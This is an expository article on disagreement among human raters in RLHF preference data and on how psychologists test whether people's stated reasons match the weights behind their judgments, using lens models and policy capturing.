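# Using raters' stated reasons to explain and repair disagreement in preference data

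## What do preference data record, and over what do raters disagree?

Developers of AI language models train them partly on people's judgments of which response is better. A rater (many papers say "annotator") reads a request and two responses to it and picks one. Preference data are records of these choices. The developers train a second model, the reward model, on these records to score any response, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert uses two short poems about a goldfish to show when the method is useful, since nobody can look up which poem is better the way a program can check a sum. People can also often say which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

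Raters who see the same pair of responses often choose differently. One may have missed an error, the request may be ambiguous, or the raters may want different things from an assistant. Developers need to tell these causes apart because a mistake calls for correction and a difference in taste does not, but both appear in the data as conflicting choices. Asking raters to explain their choices seems an obvious remedy, and several datasets now include their explanations. How far developers can rely on these explanations depends on whether people's stated reasons match what drove their judgments, a question psychologists began testing long before language models existed.

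### From a choice to a training signal

The interface limits what a rater can express. Some products offer only a thumbs up or down. Others use a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no tie. Raters can also score each response separately, for example from 1 to 5. According to Lambert, almost all developers then reduce each comparison to two labels, chosen and rejected, and store any ratings separately.

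The usual bridge from such labels to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write *a* for the reward model's score for response A and *b* for its score for response B. Then

P(rater picks A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ)

The probability that a rater picks A over B depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 0.73, and a gap of 2 would raise it to 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. The misfit for one choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Here the misfit is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so the unexpected choice changes the scores more.

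Suppose four people rate this pair and three pick A. If the developers train on all four labels, the average misfit is smallest where the formula gives A a probability of 0.75, a gap of about 1.1 between the scores. Many developers take a majority vote first, a step that *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as standard. The pair then carries the single label "A chosen", just as it would if all four raters had picked A, and the misfit keeps shrinking as the gap widens.

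Some information is lost before the vote. A bare choice records which option a rater prefers, but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices do not show which preference is stronger. A choice also merges judgments about many qualities. Accuracy, tone, length and safety may favor different responses, and the rater has to resolve the conflict somehow before choosing. *Helpful or Safe?* examines the same merging in UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by the AI model GPT-4. The raw data contain separate scores for four qualities, including honesty and helpfulness, but a widely used version keeps only one verdict per request. Where helpfulness and safety conflict, that verdict amounts to a decision about which should take priority.

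The majority vote then removes the minority's judgments and any sign of who formed the majority. This matters most when opinion is evenly split. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) points out, in a discussion of creative writing, that when agreement is close to chance, the majority verdict depends on which people happened to rate the item.

### What raters report about their own choices

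Some preference datasets record more than which response a rater chose. One addition is the rater's *stated priorities*, which are what the rater says matters in general rather than about a particular pair of responses. For example, a rater might say that accuracy matters more than style. Stated priorities resemble survey answers and can be collected before the rater sees any responses.

In *attribute ratings*, which accompany a particular choice, the rater scores named qualities or says which response has more of them. Kaufmann and colleagues describe MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs in which raters gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness alongside an overall preference. Such ratings don't by themselves show why the rater chose a response. Someone who scores response A higher for truthfulness and also prefers A has reported a perceived attribute,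 a quality they think the response has. Truthfulness may have decided the choice, or the rater may have liked A for its layout and also found it truthful. To collect a reason, the form must ask how much each quality counted in the choice.

A *free-text justification* lets raters explain their choice in sentences, including reasons the form has no box for. A *request for change* describes what would have made a response better. PRISM, a 2024 dataset of conversations between people and chatbots, contains such requests. In one record, from a copy that a user posted as *prism alignment*, the participant discussed wealth inequality with several models. The record includes scores for named attributes (86 for factuality, 28 for creativity) and the comment "Shorter blocks would be nice. but has to have enough info." None of the scored attributes concerns length, so the scores could not record the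 participant's wish for shorter blocks that still contain enough information. The comment does not explain why the participant liked one response more than another.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the largest open collection of written justifications, shows how much the instructions shape them. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions compared responses to general, scientific, programming and multilingual requests, and the released set has 40,476 pairs. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-step scale. Each also wrote a justification, which the instructions limited to one or two sentences, or 10 to 50 words. The justifications average 215 characters.

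The guidelines told the raters to start their explanations with a set formula ("@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2", or a variant), to avoid phrases such as "I think that", and to rank responses by overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. In most cases length was not supposed to affect the ranking directly, though it could break a tie. Explanations written under these rules read more like justifications for a verdict than accounts of what the rater was thinking. A rater influenced by something outside the official list had good reason to leave it out.

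To find out what the justifications mention, Wang and colleagues took the 500 most frequent words and sorted the relevant ones under five attributes. For example, "accurate" and "missing" went under correctness, and "clear" and "formatted" under coherence. For each attribute, they then calculated the share of justifications that contained at least one of its keywords.

| Attribute | HelpSteer3 (mean 215 characters) | HelpSteer2 (mean 483 characters) |
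|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 49.5% | 66.5% |
| Correctness | 49.4% | 67.7% |
| Verbosity | 31.2% | 46.5% |
| Helpfulness | 16.5% | 39.2% |
| Complexity | 9.2% | 17.1% |

Wang and colleagues call the method precise but incomplete, since a rater who writes that a response "invents a date" objects to its correctness without using a listed word. The method can also be imprecise, because "Both are accurate, but the second is easier to follow" counts towards correctness even though correctness did not decide the preference. Every share is higher in the older HelpSteer2 justifications. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the texts, since the earlier guidelines did not limit raters to one or two sentences. The shares therefore depend on how much raters wrote as well as on what they cared about.

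The figure for verbosity is the most puzzling. Nearly a third of raters used a word from the verbosity list, although their instructions told them to set length aside in most cases. Length may have swayed them anyway, but the list includes "detailed" and "thorough", and a rater could use either word to praise completeness, which the guidelines rank high. For programming requests the share rises to 38.0%. Wang and colleagues again point to the instructions, which asked raters to check whether code contained enough comments. Word counts therefore cannot show whether raters were expressing their own preferences or following the guidelines.

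HelpSteer3 is also less useful for studying disagreement because some of it was filtered out. Wang and colleagues kept only the three judgments per pair that agreed most with each other, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. They suggest that the task may have been too subjective in such cases, or that raters may have overlooked something important. Written reasons would be most useful for these dropped pairs.

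### What the disagreements look like

Zhang and colleagues instead looked for disagreement in two existing datasets. The published versions had mostly merged the raters' answers, and Zhang and colleagues released the individual judgments. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair and said whether the response they preferred was slightly or significantly better. In the HelpSteer2 data they used, which has about 12,000 pairs, raters scored responses instead of choosing between them. Three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a difference of two or more points as a significant one.

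A pair counted as diverging if raters favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who judged it significantly better. Zhang and colleagues also report weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3. The datasets differ in their raters and questions, so these figures are not directly comparable, but Wang and colleagues attribute their high figure partly to the removal of outlying judgments.

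Labels can also depend on who the raters are. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair, which allowed Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, to compare the groups. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. These are the easier pairs, so Jha treats the figure as a minimum. Both groups' labels still ranked the dataset's six AI models in the same order, because the reversals cancelled out in the averages. A reward model learns from individual pairs, where the reversals do not cancel out, so Jha expects it to reflect the difference between the groups, although the study did not train one.

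Zhang and colleagues trained reward models and found that the scores barely reflected disagreement between raters. If they did reflect it, the gap between two responses' scores would be small when raters disagree and large when they agree. With Bradley–Terry models, the size of the gap was slightly worse than guessing at identifying the pairs that sharply divided raters. This was true even when the models were trained on every rater's label instead of the majority vote, so keeping all the labels is not enough by itself. Models that predict a spread of scores for each response did better.

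To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes, grouped into four classes. The last two columns give the share of diverging pairs in which each cause appeared. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Category | What raters could disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
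|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Which reading of the request is right | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Personal taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume in the reader | 10% | 10% |
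| Refusals | Safety | Declining on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Declining because the model cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to decline at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Errors | Whether a response contains a mistake, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Raters disagree most often over verbosity in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters split between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. The zeros for HelpSteer2 probably reflect its requests more than its raters, since MultiPref includes requests from a collection that Anthropic built to test for harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' errors,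 contrary to the common assumption that a dissenting label is noise.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the table suggests, because Zhang and colleagues judged what might have divided the raters by reading the request and the two responses. To check the scheme, three of them coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement on the exact set of causes was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which they calculated to give credit for partly overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. Different readers can therefore apply the categories fairly similarly, but this doesn't establish that they found the right cause, since all three used the same evidence and none of it came from the raters.

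In the necklace example, anyone who reads the pair will notice the difference in length and write down "verbosity". The rater who chose the short answer may have wanted brevity, or may have skimmed the long answer or disliked a piece of advice in it. The label is the same in each case. The counts also cover only diverging pairs. Two AI responses often differ in length, so without a count for pairs on which raters agreed, one cannot tell whether a difference in length is associated with disagreement or is simply common.

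In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) write that the reason for a preference is usually unknown, perhaps even to the person who holds it. They use features of the responses to infer statistically what influences preferences. In 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, people were 3.5 percentage points less likely to pick the answer with more citations for each standard deviation of difference in citations. The effect of length was small and could have been chance. This is compatible with the 38% and 44% for verbosity, because if some people like long answers and others like short ones, the average effect can be close to zero even when length often divides raters.

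### Which causes a rater could report

Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements by what differs between the responses. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement in language data, sorts them by whether they originate in the data, the task or the rater. Data factors lie in the material, such as an ambiguous sentence or missing context. Task factors lie in how researchers set up the work, including the guidelines, the rating scale and the order of the items. Rater factors include a person's tastes, values, social groups and carelessness. The survey also separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not.

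A rater's stated reasons should explain disagreement best when it comes from ambiguity in the data. One HelpSteer2 request reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response gave a speech in character about being robust and scalable, while the other printed the program's command prompt and waited for a command. A rater who writes "the user wanted to type in commands" reveals one reading of the request, and a rater who praises the speech reveals another. Raters can state how they read the request without any special insight into their own minds.

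Rater factors are harder to identify from stated reasons. Raters can say that they prefer short answers, but they may be wrong about whether that preference influenced their choice. When a rater writes that a false statement is correct, the reason reveals an error that the label alone would hide. The influence of group membership is even harder for raters to recognize, since few people can say how they would have judged with a different upbringing. A rater who clicked without reading is unlikely to say so.

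Raters can report that the guidelines confused them, but they can see little else of the task factors. In HelpSteer3, for example, verdicts on general, scientific and programming requests cluster around a clear preference for one response, while verdicts on multilingual requests cluster near a tie. A different company managed the multilingual raters, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first company trained its raters to give firmer verdicts, though easier requests could also be the cause. No individual rater could have reported such an effect, because each worked under only one of the two companies.

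Stated reasons cannot explain random variation either, because a rater who would have chosen differently on another day can still give a reason for today's choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices after three days and favoured the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

Xu and Jurgens warn that the factors cannot always be separated, and the database request is an example. Its wording is ambiguous, which is a data factor. Guidelines on how to treat role-play could have removed the ambiguity, so it is also a task factor. Which of the two readings came to mind first depended on the rater, perhaps on whether they had ever used a database.

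## How can one test whether a stated reason drives a judgment?

When a rater picks a response that is both longer and more accurate, that choice alone cannot show whether length or accuracy decided it. The two explanations can be told apart over many choices, because in some pairs one response is longer and the other is more accurate. Psychologists have used this since the 1950s to check people's accounts of their own judgments. They estimate how much each feature counted across many judgments, then compare the estimate with what the person says counted.

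### The lens model

The method grew out of research on perception. People can't see an object's distance directly, so they infer it from imperfect signs, or *cues*, such as the size of the image on the retina. The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared these cues to a lens between the person and the object. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues trace the analogy to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. Heider had little interest in experiments or measurement, but Brunswik added both. One side of the lens represents how well each cue indicates what is being judged, and the other represents how much the person relies on each cue.

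Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach test, in which patients describe inkblots. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47. Hammond could also use each clinician's 78 estimates to calculate how strongly that clinician relied on each factor.

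Raters of AI responses also rely on cues. A rater usually can't observe whether a medical answer is correct, and infers it from citations, a confident tone or the amount of detail. The number of citations is a cue, and the correctness the rater infers is a perceived attribute. Often, as with the two goldfish poems, there is no measure like the IQ score to compare the judgment with, so research on preferences mostly studies the person's side of the lens.

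In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks use the lens model to identify where awareness could fail. A diner may not notice an item's position on the menu, even though it influences what they order. A doctor may notice every feature of a mammogram but be wrong about how they combine those features into a diagnosis. Similarly, one rater may not notice that a response has headings, while another notices them but wrongly believes they made no difference. Neither will give headings as a reason, so distinguishing the two cases requires also asking the raters what they noticed.

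### Capturing a rater's policy

A rater's *policy* is the way they turn cues into a judgment. *Policy capturing* means estimating that policy from the rater's judgments. Researchers first choose the cues. They ask raters what they look for, then add cues that raters might not mention or admit to. For AI responses, the cues could include factual errors, ease of reading and word count.

The researchers then prepare responses in which the cues vary independently, so that some are short and accurate, some short and inaccurate, and so on. In ordinary data, the longer response may usually be the more accurate one too, so it would be hard to tell from the raters' choices which quality mattered.

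Each person must judge many cases, because the aim is to estimate that person's policy rather than an average across people. A common rule of thumb is ten cases per cue. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, in which participants made 88 judgments each on average. It also helps to show some cases twice, as explained below.

The next step is a regression. When the judgments are ratings, Karelaia and Hogarth write the policy as

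Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

Y is the person's rating, each X is the value of a cue, each β is the weight of that cue, and ε is whatever the cues do not account for. The regression finds the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. When the rater chooses between two responses, researchers use a logistic regression on the differences between them:

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

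Here d₁ is how much more of the first cue response A has than response B, and w₁ is the weight of that cue. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but the gap between the two scores is now a sum of cue differences multiplied by one rater's weights.

The regression gives the *fitted weights* and R, the correlation between the person's actual ratings and the ratings that those weights predict. An R of 1 would mean that the ratings follow the weighted sum exactly. Karelaia and Hogarth treat R as a measure of consistency and found an average of 0.80. If the person makes choices instead of ratings, the share of choices that the fitted weights predict correctly can measure consistency.

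R may be low because the person is inconsistent or because they follow a rule that a weighted sum does not capture. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, separated these explanations using repeated judgments. Two judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, twice, several days apart. R was 0.948 for the first judge and 0.829 for the second, and the correlations between their two rounds of estimates were 0.876 and 0.836. Because random changes in judgment cannot be predicted, Hoffman divided each R by the square root of that judge's correlation between rounds. The result was slightly above 1 for the first judge, so a weighted sum accounted for practically all the stable variation in that judge's estimates. For the second judge it was 0.907, which leaves 17.7% of the stable variation unexplained (1 − 0.907²) and suggests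 a rule more complicated than a weighted sum.

Hoffman also had to rule out overfitting in the regression. The weights generalized to profiles he had not used for fitting, with correlations of 0.937 and 0.837.

### Predicting judgments without describing thoughts

Even a perfect R would not show how a person thinks. Hoffman's example is a pair of formulas, X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY). They always give the same answer for positive numbers, so no set of judgments could show which one a judge had used.

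Hoffman called a fitted policy a *paramorphic* representation of judgment, a term he took from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures, so the formula helps predict how they react but does not distinguish them. Similarly, a fitted policy predicts which judgment a person will make from which cues, but does not identify the steps in between.

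In one of Hoffman's cases, a counselling psychologist, "D", judged people's sociability from eight personality scores and described an elaborate method in which some scores mattered mainly when they were extreme and others only in pairs. Hoffman built a model with these features, and its predictions correlated with D's judgments at 0.88. A plain weighted sum of the eight scores reached 0.91. D had also overestimated the importance of both pairs, and D's stated weights for the parts of the method reproduced the judgments less well than fitted weights did.

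Hoffman warned against generalising from one person. D may have considered pairs of scores carefully each time and still reached nearly the same answer as someone who simply added everything up. The regression is therefore evidence against D's belief that the pairs made much difference to the outcome, but it cannot test D's account of how D reached each judgment.

The same limit applies to raters' reasons. Fitted weights cannot confirm or refute a reason that describes a sequence of thoughts, such as "I checked the facts first and then compared the wording." Researchers can test a claim about what changes the rater's judgments, such as "Length made no difference to me," most convincingly by varying length themselves. In ordinary preference data, a fitted weight shows only that length and choice are associated after accounting for the other measured cues.

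### Comparing stated and fitted weights in one person

Hoffman asked his judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information according to their importance. These points are *stated weights*, and how closely they match the fitted weights is the judge's *self-insight*. To make the two sets of weights comparable, researchers often rescale the fitted weights so that they also add up to 100.

Suppose a rater states weights of 60 for accuracy, 30 for clarity and 10 for length, while a regression on their judgments gives 25, 15 and 60, with longer responses scoring higher. The correlation between the two sets of weights is −0.66. Suppose also that two responses are scored from 0 to 10 on each cue and come from a collection in which responses vary equally on all three.

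| Cue | Stated weight | Fitted weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 | 25 | 8 | 5 |
| Clarity | 30 | 15 | 6 | 5 |
| Length | 10 | 60 | 3 | 8 |

With the stated weights, A scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.9 and B scores 5.3, so the rater should pick A. With the fitted weights, A scores 4.7 and B scores 6.8, so the rater should pick B. Pairs like this one, where the two sets of weights predict different choices, are the most useful for finding out which set the rater follows.

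The same arithmetic can test the reason given for a single choice. Suppose the rater picks B and writes that it was more accurate. Under the fitted policy, the difference in length added 3.0 points in favour of B, while accuracy added 0.75 and clarity 0.15 in favour of A. The stated reason contradicts both the fitted policy and the accuracy scores. The rater may still be sincere, and may have thought B was more accurate because it was longer and more detailed.

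Correlations between weights can be high by chance when there are only a few cues. If the rater had assigned the numbers 60, 30 and 10 to the three cues at random, two of the six possible assignments would have produced a correlation above 0.8. A rater with no self-insight would therefore have a one in three chance of appearing to have a lot of it.

The two policies would agree on about 69% of pairs if the differences on the three cues were independent, equally spread and normally distributed, so the figure of −0.66 is also misleading if read as a sign that they usually lead to opposite choices. Both policies reward all three qualities, so a response that is clearly better overall tends to win under either. It is therefore worth reporting both how well the weights match and how well each set predicts the choices.

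### Testing statements across raters and on new choices

Most preference datasets contain too few judgments per person to estimate everyone's policy. Researchers can still ask whether people who say a quality matters more to them also give it more weight, a question that statisticians call *moderation*. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, do this with PRISM, in which participants rated the importance of several attributes before talking to the chatbots and scoring their responses. Chen and colleagues let the weight of each attribute depend on what the person had said:

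weight of attribute k for rater i = βₖ + γₖSᵢₖ

S is the importance the rater said the attribute had, β is the weight for a rater who gave it average importance, and γ is the change in weight for each additional unit of stated importance. If β is 4 and γ is 1, a rater one unit above average has a weight of 5 and a rater one unit below has a weight of 3. If γ is zero, stated importance does not predict which raters weight the attribute more.

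Because some people rate everything as important, Chen and colleagues subtracted each person's average importance rating and divided by the spread of that person's ratings, which leaves only relative priorities. Of the 1,396 participants, 33 had given all seven attributes the same rating and so had no relative priorities to test. Chen and colleagues also reassigned people's statements to other participants at random 1,000 times. If the real pairing of statements and ratings does no better than these random pairings, the statements show no sign of carrying information about the individuals who made them.

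Moderation tests differences between raters, so it can miss errors that they all share. If all raters claim to care about accuracy 30 points more than they do, those who claim the most may still be those who care the most, in which case γ will be positive. Moderation can also miss accurate reports, because when all raters have the same priorities and report them correctly, there are no differences for γ to measure.

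A third approach is to test whether raters' statements help predict held-out choices, which are not used to fit the model. Chen and colleagues first fitted a baseline model to the features of the responses, with no information about the individual rater. They then added the raters' stated priorities and compared how often each model ordered pairs of responses correctly in held-out conversations. Holding out data is essential because any extra information, even random numbers, can make a model fit the choices it was fitted to slightly better.

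The most practical test is whether stated reasons improve predictions of a rater's next choice, since a developer needs such predictions to adapt a model to its users. It is a less direct test of self-insight. A correct statement adds nothing if the rater's priorities are the same as everyone else's, because the baseline model already reflects them. A statement can also improve predictions without being correct. For example, people who say they value creativity may tend to choose as they do because they dislike refusals. Reasons written after a choice, such as "B was more accurate", can reveal which response the rater chose, so Chen and colleagues used only the reasons from a participant's other conversations.

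### Why an accurate self-report can look wrong

Correlated cues are the oldest difficulty. In a textbook example that Hoffman discusses, one cue correlates with the judgments at 0.4, a second does not correlate with them at all, and the two cues correlate with each other at 0.707. Regressing the judgments on both cues gives weights of 0.8 and −0.566. The second cue appears to matter a great deal, but Hoffman points out that it would receive this weight even if the judge had never seen it. A rater who correctly reported ignoring it would therefore seem to lack self-insight.

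Hoffman's remedy was the *relative weight*, β × r / R², where r is the correlation between the cue and the judgments. In the example, this gives 1 for the first cue and 0 for the second, as it should. But if the second cue's correlation with the judgments rises only from 0 to 0.1, the relative weights become 1.16 and −0.16, which make no sense as shares of importance. Varying the cues independently prevents this problem.

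A cue may also vary too little to show its effect. If every response in a study is accurate, accuracy cannot influence any choice, and its fitted weight will be close to zero even for a rater who would reject a false answer. The rater in the example above could therefore have described their policy perfectly. Suppose each extra point of accuracy adds 6 to their judgment, each point of clarity adds 3 and each point of length adds 1, in line with the stated weights, but the responses differ by a standard deviation of only 0.21 points in accuracy and 0.25 in clarity, compared with 3 in length. In a standard regression, a cue's share depends on its effect per point times its spread. The products are about 1.25, 0.75 and 3, which rescale to 25, 15 and 60. This rater would still pick response A over B, as their stated weights imply.

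Whether the rater in this case has made a mistake depends on what the researchers meant by "important". The psychologist William Goldstein distinguished importance in general from importance among the options at hand, and studied with Jane Beattie how people interpret such questions. A rater can truthfully say that accuracy matters most in general, even if they choose mostly by length among these responses. Under the narrower meaning, an attribute should get more weight the more the options differ on it, other things being equal (Fischer, 1995, *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*). People asked for weights usually adjust them less than this principle requires. It would be fairer to show raters the range of responses and ask what mattered among those.

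Researchers do not agree on what a weight means either. Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, compared five formal approaches and found that some count the effect of range as part of a cue's weight, while others count it as part of the value a person places on each level of the cue. Pajala, Korhonen and Wallenius (2019) observe that it is surprisingly common to assume that a more important criterion has a larger weight. The numbers also depend on the index used. When cues are uncorrelated, Hoffman's relative weights are proportional to the squares of the regression weights, so fitted weights of 25, 15 and 60 become about 14, 5 and 81. An instruction to divide 100 points does not specify which of these scales the rater should use.

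Small samples also produce mismatches. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, PRISM participants had a median of six conversations and scored about 21 responses each, while the analysis included twelve features. Chen and colleagues simulated participants with stable differences in their weights, as large as those estimated for the real participants, and estimated each simulated person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations. For length, the two estimates correlated at only 0.044. The standard formulas for measurement error imply that even a perfectly accurate self-report would then correlate at only about 0.3 with the length weights fitted to all of a person's conversations. A weak correlation in data like these is therefore very little evidence about self-insight, because it would be expected even if people reported their weights perfectly.

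The cue may also fail to measure what the rater had in mind. For the attribute "factual and informative", Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalised words, assuming that informative text contains more of them. This count had almost no association with how factual participants found the responses they had chosen (0.01 on a standardised scale), while length had a stronger one (0.09). A rater who consistently favours responses they find factual could therefore appear to ignore factuality. In the lens model's terms, the rater's statement is about a perceived attribute, while the regression uses a cue that may contribute little to that perception.

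Researchers can also overlook cues, especially when the material is ordinary text. Karelaia and Hogarth found signs of this in tasks where people had to identify the cues themselves. For each task, one regression predicts the judgments from the cues and another predicts the correct answers from the same cues. The errors of the two regressions correlated at 0.13 on average when people identified the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 when researchers supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth conclude that people were using information missing from the models. Raters who read whole responses also have to identify the cues themselves.

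The opposite error is to blame a rater for not reporting a cue that affected the judgment only indirectly. Newell and Shanks imagine someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and chooses the last one. If the person compared each new apartment with the current favourite and switched unless the new one seemed worse, the order of the viewings affected the outcome. It would still be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced the person. Similarly, a rater who reads response A first and switches to B unless B seems worse will favour B when the two are close. A model fitted to the rater's choices will then give weight to position, even though the rater compared only quality and says so.

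Newell and Shanks therefore want questions about awareness to target the information people used. They also want the questions to come as soon as possible after the judgment, present the same material again, and avoid pressures such as the wish to give a respectable answer. PRISM falls short on timing, because participants explained their choice among the first responses only after the conversation had ended.

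Finally, the rater's policy may not be a weighted sum. Someone who likes medium-length answers will mark down both very short and very long ones, so a linear regression could give length a weight of zero. Adding the square of length to the regression fixes this. Rules that take one cue at a time are harder to handle. For example, a rater might always reject a response with a factual error if the other has none, and otherwise pick the longer one. "Accuracy comes first" describes this rule exactly, but if only 10 of 100 pairs differ in errors, length decides the other 90 and dominates the fitted weights.

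Researchers try to recover a person's judgment policy by regression, and the person tries to recover it by describing it. Either attempt can fail, so Rakow (2014) concludes in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that a mismatch between the two does not by itself establish poor self-insight. When Rakow asked mental health practitioners how they assess patients, many chose descriptions in which they looked at some information only if earlier information called for it, or in which a strength on one point could not make up for a weakness on another. Asking these practitioners to divide 100 points among a fixed list of cues would have forced them to misdescribe their own policies.

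Rakow also reports a case in which the policy was known because it was a formula that used seven cues to calculate an applicant's chance of being offered a university place. Rakow and colleagues analysed the formula's output with the regression they had used for human judges, and only five of the seven cues appeared to have a reliable influence. A person who followed the same formula and truthfully named all seven cues would have seemed to exaggerate the number they used.

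Researchers can also teach people a known policy. In *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights*, a 1978 report, Richard John and Ward Edwards taught participants a set of weights so that they could compare both the stated and the fitted weights with the true ones. For preference data, a simulation takes less work. Researchers can generate choices from a rater's stated weights, add as much randomness as the rater's repeated judgments contain, and run the planned regression on the result. If the regression does not return weights close to the stated 60, 30 and 10, the study could not have recognised an accurate self-report from this rater.

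## How well do people know the weights behind their own judgments?

Psychologists formed a low opinion of self-insight early, when few studies included a check of this kind. *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed several hundred studies of how people use information in judgments. It noted "serious discrepancies" between the weights people stated and the weights that regressions fitted to their judgments. One consistent error was that people overstated their reliance on minor cues and understated their reliance on major ones.

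The following year, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, had 13 professional stockbrokers judge stocks on eight cues. The weights the brokers stated correlated at only 0.34 with the weights that regressions fitted to their judgments, a figure Newell and Shanks still cite four decades later. Each cue was the most important one according to at least one broker, and some cues mattered less in the regressions than the brokers believed. Anyone who relied on the brokers' statements to explain why two of them disagreed about a stock could easily have picked the wrong cue. But Slovic and colleagues asked readers to treat the experiment as an illustration of the method, not a finished investigation, because their sample and the cases they used were limited. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about people in general, or even about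 stockbrokers.

Overstating minor cues would not by itself produce such a low correlation. Suppose a rater of AI responses has the weights in the first two columns below. (The third column belongs to a different rater and becomes useful later.)

| Cue | Stated weight | Fitted weight | Another rater's fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 35 | 60 | 10 |
| Clarity | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Length | 15 | 10 | 60 |
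| Tone | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Layout | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The rater gives length, tone and layout a combined weight of 40 when their true share is 15. The stated and fitted weights still correlate at 0.98 because they put the cues in almost the same order, but the mistake can change a prediction. Suppose response A is two points better on accuracy, response B is two points better on each of length, tone and layout, and the two are equally clear. B then wins by 0.8 to 0.7 under the stated weights, while A wins by 1.2 to 0.3 under the fitted weights. A correlation as low as 0.34 requires a larger error, such as people naming the wrong cue as most important or researchers measuring one of the two sets of weights badly.

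Some of the mismatch between the weights people report and the weights they use may come from how they understand the question. Newell and Shanks suspect that judges confuse how important a cue is for getting the right answer with how important it was in their own judgments. A broker asked about the weight of a company's earnings might have described how well earnings predict share prices. A rater whose guidelines rank correctness above clarity could make the same mistake by repeating that ranking when asked about their own judgments.

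### Recognising a policy and stating it

In a 1989 paper and in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), Reilly and Doherty showed each student an array of policies, with the student's own among other people's, and asked them to find their own. The students succeeded far more often than chance, and in 1989 Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight". But when the same students had to state their weights, they did no better than people in earlier studies, and the correlations between stated and fitted weights were poor to moderate.

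Some of the students looked for a number they remembered, such as the 2.5 points they had given to a certain cue. This could help them find the weights they had stated, but not the weights that the regression had produced. Harries and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, made such memories much less useful. They returned to 32 British family doctors ten months after the doctors had decided whether to prescribe drugs, such as ones that lower blood fats, for 130 hypothetical patients described by 13 cues. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights, including a chart of their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they judged. The doctors then did the same with charts of stated weights.

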